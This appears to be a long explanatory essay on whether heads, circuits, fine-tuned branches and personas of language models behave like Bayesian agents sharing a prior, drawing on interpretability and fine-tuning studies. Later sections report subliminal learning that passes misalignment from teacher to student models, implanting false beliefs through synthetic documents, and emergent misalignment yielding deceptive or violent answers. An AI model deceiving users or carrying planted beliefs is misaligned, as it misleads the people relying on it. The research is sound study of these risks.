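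For some heads, it makes no sense to read the output as even an approximate forecast. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examines how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights, names the capital of a country. One head moves the country's name to the final position, where the rest of the network uses it to find the capital. The more the head attends to the name, the more its output points toward that name in the vocabulary (a correlation of 0.90). Read as a forecast, this output would mean that the capital of France is "France". The head is much more likely to be passing on an input for a later step.

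### Stored facts against stated facts

Conflicts are easier to see when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. For *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote 62,992 prompts that give a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. Pythia-1.4b answered with the memorized city 43% of the time and the stated city 26%. Using logit attribution, they found an attention head, one of the model's 384, that favored memorized cities. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the model gave the stated city 86.2% of the time and the memorized one 4%.

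A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution, which is more drastic than removing it. Amplifying the head raised the share of memorized answers only to 50%. The head's effect did not generalize to a data set with more varied facts, where the model gave more invalid answers. Yu and colleagues found that the head mainly promotes geographical words, so it probably doesn't favor memory over context in general.

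Some of their results fit the idea of different evidence under one prior. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the less often the model accepted a false capital for it, as we would expect if the model had more evidence about that country. But irrelevant text can also displace a stored fact, though it would give a Bayesian no reason to change her mind. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six language models disregarded the trained answer in over 60% of cases when other text came first, whether or not that text was relevant.

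In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases. Text that begins this way may well repeat itself, so this isn't clearly an error. Two attention heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the contributions from heads that favored the true answer. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by 5 made the true answer the more probable one in 50% of cases, up from 4%.

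These two heads do not appear to store the facts. Ortu and colleagues found that both heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but do little to raise "Apple". Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the finding in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. GPT-2 small then favored the true answer in about half of the cases, compared with 5% before. When they also amplified the two heads, false answers nearly vanished, but in more than 1,300 of 4,329 cases the model predicted neither company. If the heads stored the fact, amplifying them should have produced the true answer more reliably.

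The question-format result also counts against the evidence reading. The prompt makes the same false claim in both formats, but the model adopts it far more often when it can finish a repeated sentence.

Later studies make it hard to say that a head consistently favors context or memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialization, and intervening on the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that half of the heads that most strongly favored the context in one kind of conflict favored memory in another. Interventions can still work well in narrow settings. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies contradictory facts that a model learned entirely from its training data. On synthetic biographies, its best method for intervening on heads had success rates between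 0.839 and 0.994, depending on the model.

### A head that corrects other heads

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained what L10H7 does, in a broader study using a large sample of web text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

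This explains why the head helps the model give the correct answer in one task and hinders it in another. On the iPhone prompts, it suppresses a copied falsehood. In sentences where Mary gives something to John and the next word should be "John", other heads correctly copy the name, and L10H7 lowers its logit. Correcting for excessive copying accounts for both effects, while an explanation based on beliefs would require the head to have accurate beliefs about companies and inaccurate ones about names. McDougall and colleagues also find that the head makes the model less overconfident overall.

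They also removed three heads that copy the name. Later heads partly made up for the loss, and L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of this compensation, because there was less copying for them to suppress. L10H7's contribution therefore depends on the prediction it corrects, whereas an independent forecaster with an unusual prior would not abandon its position just because another forecaster had left. In a conversation between forecasters, a reply depends on the previous announcement in much the same way. The corrected prediction corresponds to the reply, and the head supplies only the difference between the earlier prediction and the corrected one.

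### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

The best case for different priors comes from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and generalizes only after much more training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They explain grokking as a competition between two families of circuits. A memorizing circuit fits the training examples one by one, while a generalizing circuit carries out the arithmetic. Both give the right answers on the training data but different answers on new sums. They are like the shape and color rules, except that both are inside one network.

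Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the circuit that produces large logits from small weights comes to dominate. Varma and colleagues show that a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit does not. Above some critical size, the generalizing circuit is therefore more efficient. It also develops more slowly, which explains the delay before the network generalizes.

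They tested two predictions of this account. When they took a network that had generalized and trained it further on a small enough subset of the same data, its test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. In 200 runs on training sets near the critical size, where the two circuits can be equally matched, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one that reached 83%. The account is incomplete, because researchers have also observed grokking without weight decay.

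The two circuits are perhaps better described as two hypotheses that one learner weighs than as two agents. If we treat them as agents, they do not have a common prior, because they confidently predict different sums from the same input. Weight decay supports the one-learner description, since penalizing the squared size of the weights is equivalent to looking for the most probable weights under a normal prior. That prior covers the whole network, including both circuits.

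The network would still be a poor Bayesian learner. When it sees only some of its old examples again, it abandons a rule that fits all of them, although those examples are no evidence against the rule. It also adds the circuits' logits, where a Bayesian would average their probabilities. Suppose the generalizing circuit adds 12 to one answer's logit and the memorizing circuit adds 8 to another's. The first answer then gets a probability of about 0.98, but a Bayesian who weighted the hypotheses 12 to 8 would give it 0.6. Varma and colleagues accordingly find that accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits. They expect language models to contain many circuit families that learn at different speeds, so competition between just two distinct circuits may be unusual.

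### One belief state for the whole network

Other experiments suggest that a network can hold a single belief that its parts work on together. They use artificial data from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose state A emits the token *a* 80% of the time, state B emits it 20% of the time, and the source has a 10% chance of switching state after each token. An observer who initially gives state A a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.8 after seeing *a*. The source may then switch, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This posterior over the hidden states is the observer's belief state, and it contains everything in the past tokens that helps to predict future ones.

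When a source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the possible points form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a linear map takes a trained transformer's final residual stream to a plane where the activations closely reproduce the predicted fractal. The transformer was trained only to predict the next token, without access to the hidden states. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time, so the geometry seems to depend more on the source than on the architecture.

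A Bayesian updates this belief one token at a time, but an attention head adds up information from many earlier tokens at once. *Constrained belief updates* interprets attention as moving information within the triangle to build the final geometry. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that small transformers matched exact posteriors to within 0.001 bits on tasks that included tracking a hidden state. That paper divides inference into accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as the source changes, and retrieving stored hypotheses. A circuit that carries a belief forward, for example by turning 0.8 into 0.74, operates on the network's belief and doesn't need a separate one.

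A belief at one point in the network can also be cruder than the true posterior. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) finds a direction in the stream after attention that records whether the evidence is positive, negative or balanced, but not how much of it there is. The true belief takes five values in that task, but the direction distinguishes only three. A model might also predict well from the last few tokens without tracking a belief state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore uses such short-memory predictors as a baseline when looking for belief states in large models.

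These findings are good evidence against assigning each head its own beliefs, at least for sources with a few known hidden states. Nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary text, so the same comparison is impossible there. Even where the residual stream encodes a single posterior, heads may contribute to it in opposite directions, just as L10H7 and the copying heads push a logit in opposite directions.

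### What interventions can settle

An experimenter can find out what evidence a circuit uses by replacing its input with activations from another prompt. Chughtai and colleagues did this for the relation heads, and performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject. A stricter test would group prompts by the information a head uses, then check whether the head's contributions match the log likelihood ratios for that information. If they did, different evidence would be enough to explain its conflicts with other heads. If two circuits used the same information and still favored different answers, they might have different priors, or one might be correcting the other. Removing one circuit would help distinguish these explanations, because if the other had been correcting it, the other's contribution should shrink.

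Such experiments can mislead because other heads may compensate for a removed one, and reversing a head puts the network in a state that training never produced. Researchers who choose heads for their large effects on certain prompts will also tend to overestimate those effects. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of copying and suppression during training, avoids this overestimation by screening heads on one set of prompts, ranking them on a second and measuring their effects on a third.

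Even perfect experiments of this kind would not determine a circuit's prior. The two splits in the first table differ only in which circuit contains a constant of 2. If the circuits are heads in the same layer, moving the constant from one to the other on every input does not change what later layers receive, so no forecast changes. Each head's contribution also still varies between inputs in the same way, and this variation reflects the head's evidence. Only the starting point of each head's log odds changes, and we would call that starting point its prior. Adding a loss on each head's own output could determine the starting point, but it would also make the heads more like members of an ensemble.

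## Fine-tuning from one pretrained model

Developers who need a specialized language model usually fine-tune a checkpoint instead of training a model from scratch. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from a model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller data set. Many models can be fine-tuned from one checkpoint. This shared starting point is the closest thing to a common prior in ordinary practice, because before fine-tuning the models have the same weights and so give the same forecast for every input, including inputs unlike any training data.

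A language model's checkpoint is also a prior in an unusually literal sense, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives a probability for any text. Putting evidence in the prompt conditions this distribution on that evidence. If the model gives "It is raining." a probability of 10 in a billion and "It is raining. The street is wet." a probability of 6 in a billion, then it gives "The street is wet." a probability of 0.6 after "It is raining." Fine-tuning changes the distribution itself. A branch still has the checkpoint's prior, updated on new evidence, only if fine-tuning changes its forecasts as conditioning on that evidence would have.

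### How branches move apart

Of the reasons fine-tuned branches might differ, new data is the most compatible with a common prior. Suppose a checkpoint's prior for how often a treatment works is Beta(2,2), which has a mean of 0.5. One branch learns from a hospital where the treatment worked for 6 of 10 patients, and the other from a hospital where it worked for 2 of 10. If both branches were Bayesian, they would forecast 8/14 (0.57) and 4/14 (0.29), because they have a common prior but different private signals. If each then trained on the other's data, both would forecast 10/24 (0.42).

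Branches trained on the same data can still diverge if the strength of training differs. Suppose an estimate starts at 0.2 and moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each observation. After one observation of 1, a fraction of 10% gives 0.28 and a fraction of 50% gives 0.6. A Bayesian would reach 0.28 with a prior worth nine observations and 0.6 with a prior worth one. An engineer who sets the step size is therefore in effect choosing how much weight to give the checkpoint's estimate.

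Chance also makes the branches differ, even though they start from the same pretrained weights. By the formula for very wide networks, two branches with the same initial function and kernel become identical if they train to convergence on the same data. But a model that predicts words needs a new output layer before it can classify, and engineers usually give that layer random weights, so each branch starts with a slightly different function. In networks of ordinary width, the order of the training examples also matters.

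### A hundred runs that pass the same test

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), the classic experiment on such chance differences, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the random initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples varied between runs.

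On ordinary test pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs to test whether the models understood syntax or just relied on shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match would predict that it does. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs and averaged 19%. The best and worst runs therefore disagreed on about two thirds of these pairs. Every run scored at least 93% on pairs where matching words led to the right answer.

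This is the shape and color example in a real model. The runs started with the same weights everywhere except in the output layer. But they all received the same sentences, so their conflicting answers cannot come from a common prior unless we assume the runs had different private signals.

The runs did share some tendencies. On passive sentences, such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers", no run scored above 4%. They nearly always gave the same wrong answer, which either the checkpoint or the fine-tuning data could have caused.

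### Groups of runs with different rules

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so arbitrary details of a run determine where it ends. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined those minima in the same MNLI models by looking for loss barriers between pairs of runs, as Frankle had done.

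The runs fell into two main groups, with low barriers inside each group and high barriers between them. Models in the larger group used sentence structure, though they often relied on faulty shortcuts, such as predicting that a sentence implies every clause it contains. Models in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Juneja and colleagues also found separate groups among models trained to recognize paraphrased questions, and a model's group predicted how well it handled questions with rearranged words.

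The text classifiers show that models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint can end up in different basins, although earlier work on images had suggested that they stay in the same one. More training did not generally bring the groups together. Some runs near the boundary drifted into the larger group, but runs near the center of a group became more firmly attached to it. In effect, the seed determined which of a few ways to generalize a run learned, and further training on the same data reinforced it. The groups' scores on the ordinary test data also differed somewhat.

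### How much disagreement a shared checkpoint removes

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the runs would have varied even more if pretraining had also been repeated. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues made that comparison on ordinary test data in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021). They pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times. For three of the sizes, the table gives the share of MNLI test pairs on which two runs disagreed.

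| Model size | Same checkpoint | Different checkpoints | Disagreement that remains with a shared checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 67% |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 80% |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 85% |

Sharing a checkpoint removed a third of the disagreement between the smallest models but only 15% of it between the largest. All checkpoints of a given size came from the same pretraining recipe, so this comparison shows what shared weights add to shared training, which is surprisingly little on ordinary test pairs.

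Zhong and colleagues also split the variance in whether a run classifies a given pair correctly into a part from pretraining seeds and a part from fine-tuning seeds. For the largest model, these were 0.007 and 0.043. These values fit the table, because the chance that exactly one of two runs is right is twice the relevant variance. That gives 2 × 0.043 = 8.6% for runs with the same checkpoint and 2 × (0.007 + 0.043) = 10% for runs with different ones. Across several tasks, the fine-tuning variance was two to eight times the pretraining variance, and the ratio was higher for larger models.

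Some of this variation reflects real differences in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two BERT sizes on a small paraphrase task. After correcting for luck in the choice of test examples, it estimates that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the base model and 2.08 for the large one. Unstable fine-tuning left some runs of the large model worse than others, so they did not disagree only because they had learned different but equally good rules.

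These percentages may not hold for current models. BERT is small and old by current standards, and developers now usually keep a language model's output layer when they fine-tune it, which removes one source of chance differences. Experiments on newer models show that branches also inherit from their checkpoint a tendency to respond to the same data in the same way.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. EFE's news report *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* summarizes the main experiment. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that preferred owls. After training on the teacher's lists of numbers, the student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Numbers from misaligned teachers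 could also pass on misalignment. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same model.

A short argument about gradients explains why the starting weights might matter. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights, let Δ be the small change in the weights that made the teacher like owls, and let J be the matrix that records how sensitive the outputs on number prompts are to each weight. The change shifts the teacher's outputs on those prompts by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by

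δ = ηJᵀJΔ, so that Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step on a loss that rewards liking owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student has seen only numbers.

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its output on number prompts is 2u + v, and its liking for owls is u. Training on owls raises the teacher's u to 1, so its number output becomes 2. With η = 0.1, a student with the same starting weights that takes one step toward this output raises u by 0.4 and v by 0.2, so its liking for owls rises to 0.4. In a student that started with different weights, raising u might instead lower the liking for owls, and the same step would then change it to −0.4.

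This argument applies even if the two networks have not trained on the same data beforehand. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a test with a small classifier, in which a student learned only to match the teacher's "ghost" outputs, which do not stand for any class. The student reached 75.16% accuracy at the teacher's task if it started with the same weights as the teacher, and 9.52% if it started with different ones. Without this training, its accuracy was 8.37%.

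The argument covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee alignment later in training, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed networks that learned to classify handwritten digits in a similar way. On about 78% of steps, the student's gradient pointed at least slightly in the direction that improved digit classification. The average cosine similarity was less than 0.01, but the students reached an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

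### Shared weights and shared data in language models

In a language model, the change that passes from teacher to student may be quite simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) approximates the effect of a prompt such as "You love cats" with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. Students trained on the teacher's number lists learned a similar vector. Undoing the change in the student's activations along this vector removed more than half of the new preference. Vectors from one model, OLMo, made another model's number lists harder to predict, which helps explain why the trait tends not to pass between models.

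The teacher's preference sometimes does pass to a different model, as Tang and colleagues' comparison of initial weights and data order indicated, but the effect is usually much weaker. The table gives the median rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the teacher's favorite animal among students that exceeded every control. "Data" means the order of the text for Pythia and the text itself for OLMo.

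| What teacher and student shared | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 35.3 | 9.6 |
| Initial random weights only | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Data only | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The main result is the large drop after the first row. Models with the same initial random weights, or the same pretraining data, are much less alike in this respect than two copies of one finished checkpoint. Traces of the initial weights survive pretraining, but they don't make models as similar as sharing a checkpoint does. The OLMo column also suggests that shared text can matter at least as much as shared initial weights.

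Strong transfer also requires more than a shared checkpoint. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment at many points in Pythia's pretraining. At the earlier checkpoints, fine-tuned teachers had an almost perfect preference for the chosen animal but passed little of that preference on to students from the same checkpoint. The abilities to transmit and acquire a preference developed separately. In a variant where students learned from the teacher's probabilities, teachers fine-tuned from the step 2,000 checkpoint influenced students from later checkpoints, but later teachers had almost no effect on students from step 2,000.

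Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small addition to them. Tang and colleagues did observe it in a small Pythia model when training all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended strongly on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The model's original rate was 8.9%. The student's additional preference for wolves therefore depends largely on context.

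If owl lovers tended to write certain numbers, a sensible Bayesian would treat these lists as evidence that their author liked owls, but not as a reason to like owls too. The branches share something closer to a set of associations than to a prior. In the terms of the wide-network theory, they start with the same neural tangent kernel, so training on numbers has the same odd side effects on both.

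Training on the same data need not give models the same associations. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers without a teacher model, and changed a model's reported favorite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different seeds or data orders. Their note is preliminary, but it suggests that two models can learn from the same text and still associate different numbers with the same animal.

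### Implanting a false belief

Subliminal learning changes a branch through data that seem irrelevant, but a branch can also be trained on thousands of documents that directly assert a claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, another model wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, then turned that account into varied articles, textbooks and other documents. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

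The researchers tested how deeply the model believed the claim in three ways. They tested generality with tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To test internal representation, they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and checked how the probes classified the implanted ones.

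Most of the implanted beliefs passed. The model used them in indirectly related tasks and usually defended them in debate. Telling it that it had been fine-tuned on false information only slightly reduced its belief. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason had little effect. A persuasive prompt also led the original model to use a false fact in tasks, but it often gave up the claim when challenged.

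The results depended on how plausible the fact was. Invented news events were easy to implant, while blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were the most fragile. Ordinary Bayesian updating could explain part of this. If the documents multiplied the odds of a claim by a million, prior odds of 1 to 100 would become 10,000 to 1, but prior odds of 1 to a billion would become only 1 to 1,000.

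That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model fine-tuned on the gravity claim did not settle on one low probability. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A Bayesian would have the same posterior in both cases unless the request itself were evidence. The model probably behaved this way because the true law is connected to many other things it learned in pretraining, such as facts about orbits and the length of the year. Fine-tuning on documents about one claim may leave most of those facts in place, and the model uses them when asked for criticism.

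A stricter probe test supports this distinction between plausible and implausible facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and searched for a direction in its activations that separated true statements from false ones, including the implanted falsehoods. The resulting probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the facts the probes detected, because the probes may have responded to a side effect of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

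### Old prior or new prior

A branch is best described as the old prior plus new evidence if its forecasts match those the checkpoint would give with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt. For a small data set, an experimenter could put the examples in the checkpoint's prompt and compare the two sets of forecasts, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The comparison would be imperfect because models often make poor use of long prompts.

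Another test is to withdraw the evidence. A Bayesian who learns that some documents are fabricated returns to what she would have believed without them. The prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' experiment behaved somewhat like this, but the fine-tuned ones mostly did not. Some resistance is reasonable, because a model told that its training contained a falsehood has no proof of which claim was false. But fine-tuning does not store the old belief and the new documents separately, so the fine-tuned model has no simple way to remove the documents' effect. A plausible implanted fact therefore acts as part of a new prior against which the model weighs later evidence. The gravity claim is harder to classify, because some prompts bring out the old belief and others bring out the new one.

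Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can also behave as if they share a prior on some inputs but not on others. On most ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' runs gave the same answer, as they would if each had updated the checkpoint's prior on the same data. When the subject and object were swapped, the runs disagreed even though they had trained on the same data, so each seed had in effect produced its own prior on those inputs.

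To find out why two branches fine-tuned on different data disagree, such as those trained on the two hospitals' records, an engineer could therefore fine-tune several more branches on each hospital's records, changing only the seed. If branches with the same records agree on the disputed case but the two hospitals' branches still differ, the records are the likely cause, and pooling them may resolve the disagreement. If branches with the same records also disagree with one another, the original disagreement may be due as much to the seed as to what the hospitals observed.

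## Personas of one language model

The personas of a language model have exactly the same weights, unlike models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and differ only in the text that precedes their words. A network can write as Aristotle in one conversation and as a modern astronomer in the next, so differences in seed or data order cannot explain why the two contradict each other. Personas therefore seem the most likely of all components to have a common prior. They do share a prior about text, but it is harder to say whether they also share one about the world.

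### A mixture over authors

Because a language model learns from text by many different people, one can describe its forecast as a weighted average over possible authors:

p(next | context) = Σ p(author | context) p(next | author, context).

The first factor is the probability of an author given the text so far, and the second is the probability that that author would continue it in a certain way. An "author" can also be a character who speaks in someone else's text.

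Suppose a text is equally likely to come from an ancient astronomer or a modern one, and the next words will state what the planets circle. The ancient astronomer writes "the Earth" with probability 0.9 and the modern one with probability 0.1, so the model gives "the Earth" a probability of 0.5. If an earlier sentence mentions crystal spheres, which the ancient astronomer is 20 times as likely to mention, the probabilities of the two astronomers become 20/21 and 1/21, and the probability of "the Earth" rises to 0.86.

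Conditioning the model's distribution on one author is an ordinary Bayesian update, and the result is that persona's forecast. A single distribution over authors and their texts is therefore a common prior, in the formal sense, for all the model's personas.

The formula holds for any such distribution, so it doesn't show that a network represents authors internally. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that networks do, and they compare a pretrained model to an author who has to understand the characters' psychology. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

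### Text and the world

The crystal spheres raised the probability of the words "the Earth", but they aren't evidence about the planets. To make the difference explicit, let S be the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, and let A be the event that the author asserts S. A well-informed model that is writing as Aristotle might have

p(A | author is Aristotle) = 0.95 and p(S | author is Aristotle) ≈ 0.

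The mixture formula covers only the first kind of probability. The second kind requires a distribution over possible states of the world, which the formula doesn't contain.

If we took each persona's assertions as its beliefs about S, Aristotle and the modern astronomer would be willing to bet against each other, although one set of weights produces both. A defender of Harsanyi might say that the real Aristotle had no telescope, so perhaps he and we have a common prior about the world and different evidence. That explanation doesn't apply to the personas, because the network has learned from texts about telescopes whichever character it is playing, and Aristotle's lack of evidence is part of the role.

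A model's answer alone may not show whether a persona lacks some knowledge or the model is withholding it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to make Alice lie, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know. The answer would be the same in both cases. False claims raise a similar problem. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have included the error on purpose or may believe it.

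### Whether a role changes what the model treats as true

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to distinguish acting from belief by examining models' activations and challenging the models' claims. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five types representing the outlook of an era.

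For each persona they prepared 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the persona would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Another 120 "era-false" statements covered the same topics but were ones the persona would have rejected. They induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
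- In-context learning put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character.
- Open Character Training began with a short "constitution" that described the character's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that followed the constitution to its own out-of-character answers, then trained on descriptions of itself written in character.

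For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area, here medical advice, makes it express malicious views on unrelated subjects.

For the internal measure, Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. In the first behavioral test, they inserted a false claim as if the model had said it earlier, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model defended the claim. In the second, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

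| Training | Rise in probe score, Llama | Rise in probe score, Qwen | Claims defended, Llama | Claims defended, Qwen | Claims used in reasoning, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14.2% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 0.089 | 62.3% | 41.6% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the Llama models acted their parts very well, answering questions about their name, birthplace and era in character 98.4% of the time. But when challenged, they gave up the persona's false beliefs about six times out of seven, often while still speaking in character. False statements that were believed in the persona's era scored 0.43 on the probe, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. Prompting and in-context learning, like fine-tuning, changed the probe scores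 very little.

The same fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the statements that were accepted then and are still true. Darwin would have been ready to assert both these and the accepted statements that later science overturned. So modern knowledge seems to affect which claims the models will defend, even when they play someone who lacked it, though part of the gap may arise because the true statements are more obvious. The role had some effect, since the models defended only 0.5% of the era-false statements.

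Open Character Training had a deeper effect on the Llama models. They defended most of the claims that people of the era believed, and they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Probe scores for those truths also fell on probes retrained for the new models, but not on the original model's probe.

The table's three increases for Llama are not directly comparable. The 0.28 figure comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, not from anything Darwin believed. The defense rate for emergent misalignment covers a wider set of false claims. The figure for character training is the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at a middle layer, where the original model's probe did no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At the deeper layer used for emergent misalignment, the gap was 0.201,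 which brings the two methods' results closer together.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Era-believed statements are plausible-sounding falsehoods, unlike the plain facts the probes were trained on. For this reason they use "belief" as shorthand for the results of their tests. The two kinds of test agree, but fairly weakly. Persona-trained models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

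### Emergent misalignment as a change of author

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) recount in *Where is the Mind?* that the model then gave anti-human, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explain this with their persona selection model. On this view, training after pretraining selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. One predicts an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

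Suppose a malicious programmer writes insecure code half of the time, a helpful one does so 0.1% of the time, and the odds of malice start at 1 to 999. One insecure example multiplies those odds by 500, to about 1 to 2, and a second raises them to about 250 to 1. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers might supply it equally often, and the example would not change the odds. Including such a request in the training examples, a technique called inoculation prompting, does keep models from becoming broadly misaligned.

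Marks and colleagues think that describing fine-tuning as exactly this kind of conditioning is somewhat too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless question about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the dice question 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. An accurate predictor of the user's text would not favor the outcome the Assistant prefers, so the Assistant's preferences apparently affected the model's prediction.

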